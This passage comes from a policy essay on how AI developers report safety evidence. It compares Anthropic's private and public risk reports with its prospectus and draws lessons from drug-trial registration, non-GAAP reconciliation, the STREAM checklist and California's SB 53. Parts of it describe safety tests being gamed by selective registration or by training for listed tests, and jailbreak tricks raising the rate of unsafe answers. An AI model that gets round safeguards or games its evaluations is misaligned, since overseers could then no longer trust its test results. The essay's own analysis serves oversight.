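METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had its own test results and people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. A regulator who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed the faults in the argument, and those faults could lead to a wrong conclusion about the next model.

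### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while METR was doing its work. In early November, the company stated in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated research, as Cotra quotes it. In an amended prospectus on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

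| When (2026) | Where | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private risk report | Just below 2, and plausibly above it |
| Early November | Prospectus | "May imminently meet" it |
| November 5 | METR's review | Plausibly crossed by July 15 |
| November 10 | Amended prospectus | Met, because of expected progress |

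Anthropic may have played the danger down for investors. "May imminently" puts in the future something the company had privately called plausible in August. Crossing the threshold could bring stricter safeguards or new regulation, and investors would want to know how likely that was. The change came five days after METR's review, which could suggest that outside scrutiny prompted it.

But Anthropic may simply not have completed its formal decision when it first filed, or its forecasts may have changed. The threshold covers expected as well as observed progress, so the company could move from "may" to "has" without any new result from an existing model. The dates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

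Securities law also gives companies a reason to warn too much. Shareholders who lose money can sue over an important risk that a prospectus left out, but hardly anyone sues over a warning about a danger that never appeared, so a careful lawyer will include risks the company thinks are unlikely. Suppose companies include a particular warning 95% of the time when the danger is real and 80% of the time when it isn't. An investor who starts out 40% confident that the danger is real should rise only to about 44% after reading the warning. This incentive could make a prospectus sound more alarming than a safety report even if the company believed the same thing when it wrote both.

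If AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, the company may stay ahead of its competitors, so reporting this could raise the share price even though it worries regulators. As in Farrell and Gibbons's model, Anthropic then has a reason to claim rapid acceleration to investors and modest acceleration to regulators, but both audiences can read the prospectus and the public risk report.

Deciding between the two main readings would require comparing the prospectus with Anthropic's private estimates on the day it filed. Anthropic understated the danger if those estimates were more worrying than the prospectus, and was warning defensively if they were less worrying. The private wording from August favours the first reading on this one threshold, but it was almost three months old by then.

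Anthropic also addressed the general public that year, in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026). In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, described AI helping with an Ebola outbreak and finding more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. Someone who read only the foreword would feel more optimistic than someone who read the risk report. But the full document covers safety as the first of its five subjects, and describing benefits is part of its purpose. It would fail the earlier test only if a reader relied on it for a decision that the risk report would have changed.

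### Late and missing model cards

Google, OpenAI and xAI have each released models before publishing a safety report, or without publishing one. When the report comes late, everyone eventually gets the same document, but customers must make their early decisions without it.

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25, 2025. It published the model card, its name for a system card, on April 16. Google had earlier told the news site TechCrunch that it had tested the model for safety but had not yet published a card because the release was experimental. Ordinary users already had access to the model, however. The distinction would have been reasonable if only a few testers could use it. The first card was short, and outside specialists complained that it didn't mention Google's policy for dangerous capabilities.

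OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model (one at the limit of what AI can do). That is a good argument about catastrophic risk if OpenAI had already tested a more capable model. It doesn't help a business that wants to know how often GPT-4.1 itself leaks files, since a less capable model can be easier to trick. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later, in August.

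These delays don't show that the companies were hiding bad results, since a report may take longer to write than managers are willing to delay a launch. But a customer who signs a one-year contract on launch day can't use a card that arrives in the fourth week when deciding whether to sign. Under the unravelling argument, customers should treat a missing card as a bad sign, but Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment suggests that many will not.

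There is less evidence on whether these companies tell different audiences different things, because outsiders have seldom compared their private and public reports. An exception is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. This is reassuring about that study, but the companies volunteered for it, and it covered one kind of risk over four weeks.

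### What Tesla told its regulator and its customers

Tesla's driving software is a clearer comparison because its letters to a regulator became public. In late 2020, Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that neither its Autopilot system nor its "Full Self-Driving Capability" package made a car autonomous. Tesla described the city driving feature as driver assistance and expected the finished version to remain that. Companies that test autonomous cars in California need a permit and must report how often a human has to take over. Driver assistance is exempt from both requirements.

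Tesla sold customers a product called Full Self-Driving. Its website described a car designed to make whole journeys with no action from the person in the driver's seat, but also warned that the features then available needed active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. Tesla could therefore point to this warning as a true statement in its marketing that matched what it had told the regulator.

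The contradiction arose partly because Tesla described current capabilities to its regulator and planned ones to its customers. But its letters to the regulator also said that it expected the city driving feature to keep needing a human driver. A customer who had read that might have refused to pay thousands of dollars in advance for the package. The department accused Tesla of misleading advertising in 2022 and adopted a judge's finding against the company in December 2025. The finding rested on what the marketing would lead a customer to believe, which is easier to establish than what Tesla's managers intended.

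An AI developer's sales page might promise an agent that completes a company's accounts on its own, while its terms of service require the customer to check every figure. The terms are public, so a careful customer can find them. The difference matters most when the developer advertises a price on the assumption that nobody will have to check the figures.

### What developers leave out for everybody

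Comparing two reports can't reveal what is missing from both. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked for such gaps in 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 183 evaluations published after release. The developers' reports contained little about social harms, and their coverage of bias and environmental effects had declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but they could not answer questions such as where training data came from, because only the developers had that information.

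Scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies out of 100 on what they disclose, averaged about 41 in 2025, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had changed the questions and the set of companies, so the fall doesn't prove that any particular company became more secretive. The differences within 2025 are more informative, with IBM scoring 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scoring 14. The index measures disclosure, not safety, so a company could score well by candidly describing a dangerous model.

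METR could find a gap between two versions of Anthropic's August report because Anthropic had written a detailed private version and let outsiders read it. A company that follows the incentive Ezell and Bucknall describe, and never produces the information, leaves no second document to compare. Ranking companies by their known discrepancies would therefore penalise those that kept the best records and allowed the most access.

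The same problem makes intent hard to judge. A cautious scientist, a lawyer worried about trade secrets and a manager hoping to avoid regulation could each have changed "plausibly above 2" to "not yet". Earlier drafts and the comments on them might show who made the change, but neither METR's reviews nor the published reports include them. Reuel and colleagues' interviews with developers suggest a less deliberate explanation for some omissions. Developers often gave disclosure a low priority unless it helped sell the product or a regulator required it.

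## Standard formats, advance registration and reconciliation

Regulators can make some kinds of strategic reporting harder without proving anyone's motives. They can give developers a fixed list of items to report, so readers notice a missing entry. They can ask developers to register their tests in advance, so nobody can choose the outcome measure after seeing the results. And they can require a *reconciliation*, a table showing step by step how a figure the developer defined differs from a standard one.

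| Remedy | What it makes harder | What a developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of items | Silently leaving out a listed item | Run weak tests and report them fully |
| Advance registration | Hiding a test or switching its main outcome | Try tests privately, then register those the model passes |
| Reconciliation | Relying on a flattering measure of its own | Influence the standard figure itself |

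Medicine and accounting have had rules like these for years, and medicine provides the best measurements of what happens without them.

### What the regulator saw and what doctors read

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the trials it plans to rely on. It must specify in advance how it will collect and analyse the data, then report the results using those methods and submit the raw data. Doctors mostly learn about the same trials from medical journals, where companies and researchers have more choice about what to publish.

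*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the two versions for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants.

| FDA's conclusion | Trials | Journal agreed with the FDA | Journal presented the trial as positive anyway | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

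Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive, but the FDA knew that only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) were.

The drugs worked better than a placebo on average, but the journals overstated the benefit. Measured in standard deviations, the average benefit was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. By the FDA's figures, the trials published in the journals had an average benefit of 0.37, so roughly 0.06 of the exaggeration came from leaving trials out and 0.04 from how the journals reported the trials they printed. In the 11 misleading articles, the drug had failed on the outcome that the company named in advance. Nine of the articles omitted that result, and the other two gave more prominence to a better one.

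Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the unfavourable trials or journals had rejected them. Either way, registration with the FDA protected the FDA but not doctors, who could not easily consult its files. A confidential register of AI safety tests would leave customers in the same position as those doctors.

### What public registration changed

In 2005, leading medical journals began to require public registration of trials, and a 2007 US law made it compulsory for many of them. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in a follow-up covering 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

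| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable trials that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
| Average benefit in the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average benefit in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Exaggeration | 0.10 | 0.05 |

(The first figure is 11% rather than 3 in 36 because the follow-up counts the older trials slightly differently.) The exaggeration halved, but the true benefit was also smaller, so the exaggeration as a share of the true benefit fell only from about 32% to 21%.

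Of the 15 unfavourable trials of newer drugs, six never appeared in a journal. Two more appeared only in a joint article, which combined them and handled patients who dropped out by a method other than the company's stated main one. The combined result was positive, and readers learned only on the fifth page of the results that each trial had failed by itself.

Turner and colleagues also list each trial's public registry number, if it had one. Eight of the 15 unfavourable trials did, and journals accurately reported six of those. The other two were the pair in the joint article. Of the seven trials without a number, six went unpublished. We would expect this if public registration makes a trial hard to hide, but five of those six trials tested the same drug, so a few decisions about one product could explain much of the pattern. Lawsuits and bad publicity had also made hiding trials riskier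 by then, and Turner and colleagues think reporting might have improved considerably without the new rules.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found a larger change in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. From 2000 onwards, when researchers had registered every trial before publishing it, only 2 of 25 did. Twelve of those 25 showed a benefit on another outcome related to heart disease, which researchers might have presented as the main result under the old rules.

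Registration is a plausible cause, but the study can't prove it. None of the earlier trials were registered before publication and all of the later ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the difference. Ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, which made it harder for a new drug to add much benefit. The institute had also become more involved in designing the trials. The share of trials using placebos hardly changed, so Kaplan and Irvin could rule out one alternative, that the later trials compared drugs with effective treatments instead.

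The study is also weaker evidence about advance registration than its usual summary suggests, because 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year the public registry opened. Their researchers could not have registered there before that work began, though they may still have done so before seeing any results, which is the important thing.

### Outcomes that changed anyway

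Registration makes it possible to catch researchers who switch outcomes, but only if someone compares the published outcomes with the registered ones. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a trial-reporting checklist that allows researchers to change their outcomes as long as they say so.

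Of the 67 trials, 58 had at least one undeclared discrepancy. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes specified in advance and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 5.4 outcomes per trial without saying they were new. The count of 58 may overstate the problem, since it includes trials that only left out a secondary outcome. Thirteen trials failed to report a main outcome as specified, and the project did not assess whether the changes made the treatments look better. Earlier studies that did assess this found that switching outcomes favoured significant results in half the trials.

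Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Both said they lacked the space to print every outcome, although their articles included extra outcomes that were not declared as additions. The *New England Journal* also said that interested readers could compare the article with the registration, which took the research team between one and seven hours per trial. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that outcomes specified in advance sometimes turn out to be badly chosen. That is true, but articles should still declare any change.

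Registration also does little to prevent misleading interpretations of results. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* tracks 105 antidepressant trials from the FDA's files to publication. Journals published 15 unfavourable trials without changing the main result to a positive one, but five of the abstracts still concluded that the treatment worked, which would have misled a doctor who read only the abstract.

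### Registering a safety test

Before testing, an AI developer could register which version of a model it will test, which tests it will run and how many times, and what result would change its conclusion. A reader who knows that the developer planned nine runs will not mistake the best score for a typical one. According to the theory of commitment, registering the testing plan makes it believable.

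A rule requiring advance registration would be easier to evade in AI testing than in medicine. A drug trial takes months and needs hundreds of patients, so a company can't easily run one in secret first. An AI developer can run many safety tests in an afternoon. Suppose an unsafe model has an independent one-in-three chance of passing each of five tests. It will pass at least one 87% of the time. The developer can then register that test, run it again and truthfully report that it followed its plan.

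It would help if an outsider chose the registered tests, or if the developer had to report every earlier run of a test it registers. But nobody could confirm that the report was complete without access to the developer's records.

Requiring developers to register every test they run during training could also discourage useful exploration, because researchers often find dangerous behaviour by trying things they had not planned. It would be more practical for developers to register only the tests they will rely on when deciding whether to release a model, and to report any other findings as exploratory.

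### Reconciling a flattering figure with a standard one

Companies that publish a non-GAAP measure, such as a profit figure that leaves out certain costs, face a different restriction. In December 2001, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned that fraud law applied to these measures. It adopted formal rules in 2003, according to Deloitte's *Overview and History of the SEC’s Guidance on Non-GAAP Measures and Metrics*. Under the SEC's *Regulation G*, a company that publishes such a measure must also give the most comparable official figure and reconcile the two. For forecasts, it must quantify the reconciliation only as far as it can without unreasonable effort. In annual and quarterly press releases, the official figure must be at least as prominent as the company's own, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *The Role of Auditors in Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key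 Performance Indicators*.

The company in the earlier example had an official loss of $10 million but announced an adjusted profit of $30 million. Its reconciliation would show that it had added back $25 million of staff pay in shares and $15 million for closing an office. The company can still report its preferred measure, and an investor who accepts that the closure was a one-off but thinks staff pay is a normal cost can subtract the $25 million and get a profit of $5 million.

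Kolev, Marquardt and McVay (2008), in *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting*, found that after the SEC intervened, the costs that companies left out of their own earnings measures were less likely to recur. Companies that stopped publishing such measures had previously been leaving out more costs that recurred, so the rules seem to have led some of the worst offenders to stop. But costs labelled as special items became more likely to recur, which suggests that some companies had moved ordinary expenses under that label.

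*Has the Regulation of Non-GAAP Disclosures Influenced Managers' Use of Aggressive Earnings Exclusions?* also reports some evidence that companies became more cautious after the reforms, as they were less likely to leave out recurring costs that financial analysts would have kept in. Neither study can fully separate the effect of the reconciliation rule from that of the accounting scandals and tougher enforcement in the same years.

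From January 2027, companies that use international accounting standards will have to follow a stricter rule, IFRS 18. It covers any profit subtotal that a company devises itself and uses publicly to give its managers' view of its performance. In a note to its accounts, the company must explain how it calculates the figure and why the figure is useful, reconcile it with the closest standard one, and show how each adjustment affects tax and minority shareholders. If the company changes the measure, it must explain why and normally recalculate the previous year's figure to match. Auditors check the note along with the rest of the accounts, whereas they usually don't audit a reconciliation in an American press release. IFRS 18 covers only income and expenses, though, so a company could instead emphasise its cash flow or its number of customers.

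An AI developer could reconcile its own leak rate in the same way. Suppose it makes 1,000 attempts to trick a model into leaking files and announces that 0.5% succeeded.

| Step | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Standard measure: the model opened a confidential file | 30 |
| Leave out files that never left the company | −12 |
| Leave out leaks that a human reviewer stopped | −8 |
| Leave out attacks the developer considers unrealistic | −5 |
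| Developer's own measure | 5 |

The standard rate is 3%. A small business with no human reviewer can add back the 8 leaks that a reviewer stopped, which gives 1.3%. A hospital might consider it a serious breach for the model to open a patient's file at all, and would then use the full 3%. Neither could work out its rate from the 0.5% alone. The table would also be useful when a developer changes its definition. If the developer had to recalculate the old model's score on the new basis, as IFRS 18 requires for profits, it could not present a narrower definition as progress.

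AI has no standard measure yet. A regulator or an industry body would have to set one, and developers would lobby for the definition that suited their own models.

### When companies change something else instead

A company that can no longer adjust a figure on paper may change its behaviour to get the same figure. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the United States passed in 2002 after several accounting scandals, made executives personally certify their companies' accounts and tightened the supervision of auditors. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) examined how companies managed their reported earnings before and after the Act.

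They estimated how much companies managed their profits through accruals and how much through business decisions, such as offering unusual discounts, overproducing to spread fixed costs, or cutting research and advertising. Management through accruals increased steadily until 2002 and then fell, while management through business decisions declined and then rose. Auditors can question an optimistic accrual, but they have no grounds to object to a cancelled advertising campaign.

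The scandals could have caused part of the shift, since they made investors and auditors more suspicious of accruals at the same time. The total amount of profit management is also hard to compare across the two methods. Still, the finding suggests that a reporting rule should not be judged only by the behaviour it targets. If regulators standardise one test of chemical knowledge, they should expect scores on that test to improve whether or not the models become safer.

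### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is the most detailed format for reporting tests of dangerous abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It covers tests in which a model answers a fixed set of questions about chemistry or biology, and its 28 items fall into six groups.

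| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Which danger the test concerns, which scores would rule it in or out, and a sample question |
| Questions and grading | How many questions there were and of what type, who wrote the answers, who or what graded them, and how often graders agreed |
| Getting the model's best performance | Which version took the test, which safeguards were on, and what prompts and tools it had |
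| Results | Typical or best scores, margins of error, number of runs, and scores under other conditions |
| Comparison | How human experts did, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would have changed it, expected progress, time for review before release, and any disagreements |

Each item earns one point, half a point or nothing. The information has to be in the developer's own report, so citing someone else's paper doesn't count. If an answer would be dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent organisation and print that organisation's statement about it. This lets developers withhold a method for safety reasons without being the only judge.

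*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed available. It counted 23 items, because some items on the checklist are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23, and none met the other seven. Individual tests met far fewer items than this combined total.

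| Report | Most items at least partly met for any one test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 that applied |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of how the developer tried to get the model's best performance, or a clear statement of what evidence would have changed its conclusion. All three came out before STREAM, so these figures are a baseline and don't show whether the checklist works. The scores also involve judgement, although the researchers discussed every report together and invited the companies to object.

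Two of their examples show how much a missing item can matter. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the others. (One comparison is rough, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.)

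The other example is a test of troubleshooting in virology. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version in which the model picks a single answer, which suggests no progress. On the harder version, in which the model must select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The test's designers recommended the harder version only after OpenAI had published, so OpenAI had not ignored their advice. But a reader who saw only the first pair of scores would have missed a real increase in ability.

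Official rules are less specific about format. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model, and to say how far outside evaluators were involved. Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), developers that sign up send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, but must publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks. The office can therefore hold a fuller version than customers see.

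### One vague claim, rewritten

Suppose a developer writes: "Extensive testing found that our model gives no dangerous help with biological weapons." McCaslin and colleagues supply a model answer for every item on their list. Applying the same approach, with invented figures, gives something like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | A small group with undergraduate training in biology that needs help with laboratory work |
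| Test | All 120 questions of a test on solving laboratory problems, selecting every correct answer |
| Model | The released version, and the same model without its safeguards |
| Method | One run of each version, with standard prompts and no internet access |
| Score without safeguards | 41% (95% confidence interval 32% to 50%) |
| Score with safeguards | 6%, mostly because the model refused to answer |
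| Human comparison | 12 specialists averaged 38% on the same questions |
| Rule set in advance | A score below 30% without safeguards would rule out specialist-level help |
| Conclusion | The test does not rule it out, so the developer is relying on its safeguards |

The developer could have defended the vague sentence by citing the 6%. The full entry shows that the underlying model does about as well as specialists, and that the safety claim depends on nobody bypassing the safeguards. A regulator would want to know how hard the safeguards are to bypass. It could also object to the single run or the lack of internet access, either of which may have lowered the score.

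### Results with and without safeguards

In 2025, Bowen and colleagues proposed that developers always report both types of score in the example, with and without safeguards, and STREAM recommends the same. Readers need the score without safeguards to tell what an attacker would gain by getting around them, and the score with safeguards to tell whether they work.

Suppose two models both score 6% with safeguards, but one scores 41% without them and the other 8%. Ordinary customers may find them equally safe. A government worried about theft should be much more concerned about the first, because a thief who copied the model could remove its safeguards. The score without safeguards also matters for a model that anyone can download, since users can retrain it to remove them.

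A score without safeguards can also understate a model's ability. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 did better on two tests with its safeguards than without them. Training the model to stop refusing may have made it slightly less capable. A developer should therefore not treat the lower of the two scores as the model's true ability.

A related kind of paired report measures how well safeguards work under attack. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight downloadable models the same harmful requests, first in plain form and then disguised by known tricks. The rate of unsafe answers rose from about 11% to 19%. An industry consortium produced the benchmark, not a regulator, but its shared definition of an unsafe answer is the sort of standard measure that a reconciliation would need.

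### Who did the testing, and with what access

Even a complete description of a test omits much of what readers need to know about the tester. "Outside experts found no serious problems" means little if the experts had two days and could only type questions into the finished product, but more if they had two months, access to the model without safeguards, and a fee that did not depend on the result.

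In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a standard summary of an evaluation's context. It covers who the evaluators were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. They also want evaluators to justify their choices and to state their assumptions and the limits of their findings.

One study scored 20 reports that developers and outside evaluators published between 2023 and 2025. Each feature received 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account.

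| Feature | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who they were | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection and payment | 0.15 |

Seventeen of the 20 reports contained nothing about how evaluators were selected or paid, and 13 contained nothing about access. These omissions are hard to justify on safety grounds, because details such as the length of a contract would not help someone build a weapon. The scores measure openness rather than quality, so a report that admitted and justified having no outside review would get full marks for that feature. Scores also varied within companies, with averages for four Google DeepMind documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

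### Old tests, empty phrases and training for the list

AI models improve so fast that a standard test can become useless within a year or two. If every new model scores 95%, the test no longer shows which one is more dangerous, and requiring it wastes time. This is a strong objection to fixing a list of tests, but a weaker one to fixing a list of details that developers must report about whichever tests they use, because readers will want the number of runs and the margin of error for next year's test too. McCaslin and colleagues call their list version 1 and expect to revise it. When a test changes, the developer can run the old and new tests once on the same model so that readers can still follow the trend.

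People can also fill in a required item with empty phrases. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten research papers and found that nine had a real discussion of their limitations, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. This was a small pilot coded by one person, so the figures are rough. The difference is still unsurprising, because researchers can write about limitations in an afternoon but need someone else's cooperation for an independent check. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent empty answers by asking narrow questions. Someone asked "How did you develop the test?" can reply with a paragraph about rigorous processes, whereas "Did anyone independently check the answers?" needs a yes or a no.

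Standard formats can also make reports long, and companies can hide bad news in complexity. McCaslin and colleagues say that a few sentences are enough for many of their items, but their template takes up three pages, so using it for twenty tests would fill sixty. A developer could put the full entries in an appendix and give customers one table with each test's scores, human comparison and conclusion.

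The most serious objection is that developers will work on whatever the checklist covers. STREAM covers question-and-answer tests, but not trials of how much a model helps real people in a laboratory or open-ended attempts by experts to misuse it. A developer whose model did badly in one of those could describe the result in a vague paragraph and still score well. A developer could also score well with poor tests, because STREAM assesses only how fully a developer describes them. A company that advertised a high STREAM score as evidence of safety would be misusing the score.

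A regulator can look for this substitution by occasionally adding a new test of the same ability. If a developer's models have gained 20 points on the listed test since last year but only 5 on an equally difficult unlisted one, the developer has probably been preparing them for the listed test. Developers want low scores on tests of dangerous knowledge, so there the warning sign is a model that does badly on the listed questions and well on new ones.

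## Equal access, false-statement rules and outside checking

A developer can fill in every item of a standard format and still show the completed document to some readers months before others, possibly without anyone checking it against the developer's own records. Rules on equal access, misleading statements and outside review are meant to address these problems.

### Telling every investor at once

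American companies used to tell favoured analysts and fund managers about their prospects in private calls. Suppose a company's shares trade at $50 and will fall to $45 when it announces on Thursday that its profits are down. A fund manager who hears on Monday and sells 100,000 shares before the announcement avoids a $500,000 loss, which falls on the buyers instead.

The SEC adopted Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") in 2000 to stop companies from disclosing important information selectively. If a company deliberately gives important unpublished information to market professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, it must publish the information at the same time. If it discloses such information by accident, it must publish it promptly. The rule exempts disclosures to people who have agreed to keep the information confidential, and it doesn't cover ordinary dealings with customers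 or regulators.

Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang (2003), in *Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment*, found that companies published more forward-looking statements about their earnings soon after the rule took effect, although critics had expected them to stop sharing information. Share prices before an earnings announcement were also closer to their level after it. But technology shares were collapsing at the time, which also gave companies more to explain. Gomes, Gorton and Madureira (2007), in *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital*, found that small companies lost analysts and had to pay more to raise money. The effect was stronger for companies with complex information to communicate, perhaps because such information is harder to convey in a public announcement than in a long conversation.

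AI safety evidence is complex too, so a similar rule for AI customers might have the same drawback. A developer that warned one business about a newly discovered leak would have to warn them all. This would stop developers from quietly reassuring their largest clients, but also from giving the most exposed customers time to protect themselves before attackers found out. A rule could allow early warnings under a confidentiality agreement, as Regulation FD does, and set a date for telling everyone else. It still wouldn't apply to results that the developer shared with nobody.

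### Who receives what in California

California's SB 53 deliberately gives different audiences different documents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning: companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices but gives government bodies some power to verify their claims.

The main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The table follows the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

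| Recipient | Document | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Public | A framework explaining how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk | Review every year; publish and justify important changes within 30 days |
| Public | A transparency report summarising the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | By the release of each new model |
| Office of Emergency Services | A summary of catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
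| Office of Emergency Services | A report of any critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it |

Only officials with a specific need may read the internal-use summaries, and the public can't obtain them under the state's public records law. The Act requires the office to review incident reports, but for the summaries it requires only that the office set up a way to receive them and keep them secure.

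An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of this requirement among the changes that legislators made to satisfy opponents. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Because the assessments are not public, people can learn about an unreleased model such as Anthropic's Model 2 only if the developer chooses to mention it or somebody leaks it.

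A developer may redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, but not to protect its reputation. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. A labelled redaction at least lets readers know that information was withheld, which in Dye's model makes them more suspicious of silence. But the public reports are only summaries, so a developer can often avoid redacting an awkward detail by leaving it out.

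### Whether a true but selective report is illegal

SB 53 bans developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their framework. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

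The word "misleading" should cover at least some paltering. In the opening example, two of the developer's twenty results showed its model helping too much with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The developer might describe its chemistry testing in several ways.

| What the developer publishes | Probable position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| "Our tests found no dangerous help with chemistry" | False, and illegal unless the developer reasonably believed it |
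| "The model refused every request in our standard chemistry test", with the two bad results left out | True but probably misleading |
| Nothing about chemistry | Not a misleading statement, but perhaps an incomplete summary of its assessments |

American securities law makes a similar distinction between half-truths and silence. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a half-truth can violate the part of the main antifraud rule that covers misleading statements, but pure silence can't. California's courts don't have to read SB 53 the same way, but its wording also requires a statement. The separate duty to summarise results therefore matters, because a developer can't satisfy it by saying nothing.

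The Act would probably not help a customer who bought the model after reading that leaks were "down 60%". It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A customer misled about ordinary leaks would have to rely on contract law or general consumer protection.

The good-faith exception would make some real cases hard to prosecute. For example, Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2 matched its best guess. A prosecutor would first have to establish that this claim about research speed was a claim about catastrophic risk, and then show that leaving out the uncertainty was unreasonable or in bad faith. But without the exception, a developer could face a penalty for an honest forecast that turned out wrong, and its lawyers would advise it to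 make no forecasts.

### The first accusations

No company appears to have been penalized under SB 53 so far, though a watchdog called the Midas Project has accused OpenAI several times of breaking it. The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated as a high cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards for a model with this rating, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the framework required the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its tests had not shown that ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it.

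OpenAI had explained this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model, but someone who read only the framework could reasonably have expected the safeguards. A developer that interprets its own rules after testing a model has much the same freedom as one that sets the pass mark after seeing the score.

The second set of accusations concerns a framework for regulators that OpenAI published in May. In it, OpenAI said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these tiers. It assessed them under its older Preparedness Framework instead, which the Midas Project says doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI said that the May framework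 explains how its existing practices meet legal requirements, and that it was confident it had complied with the law. Even if OpenAI is right about the law, someone who read the May framework would expect the system cards to include risk tiers, and they don't.

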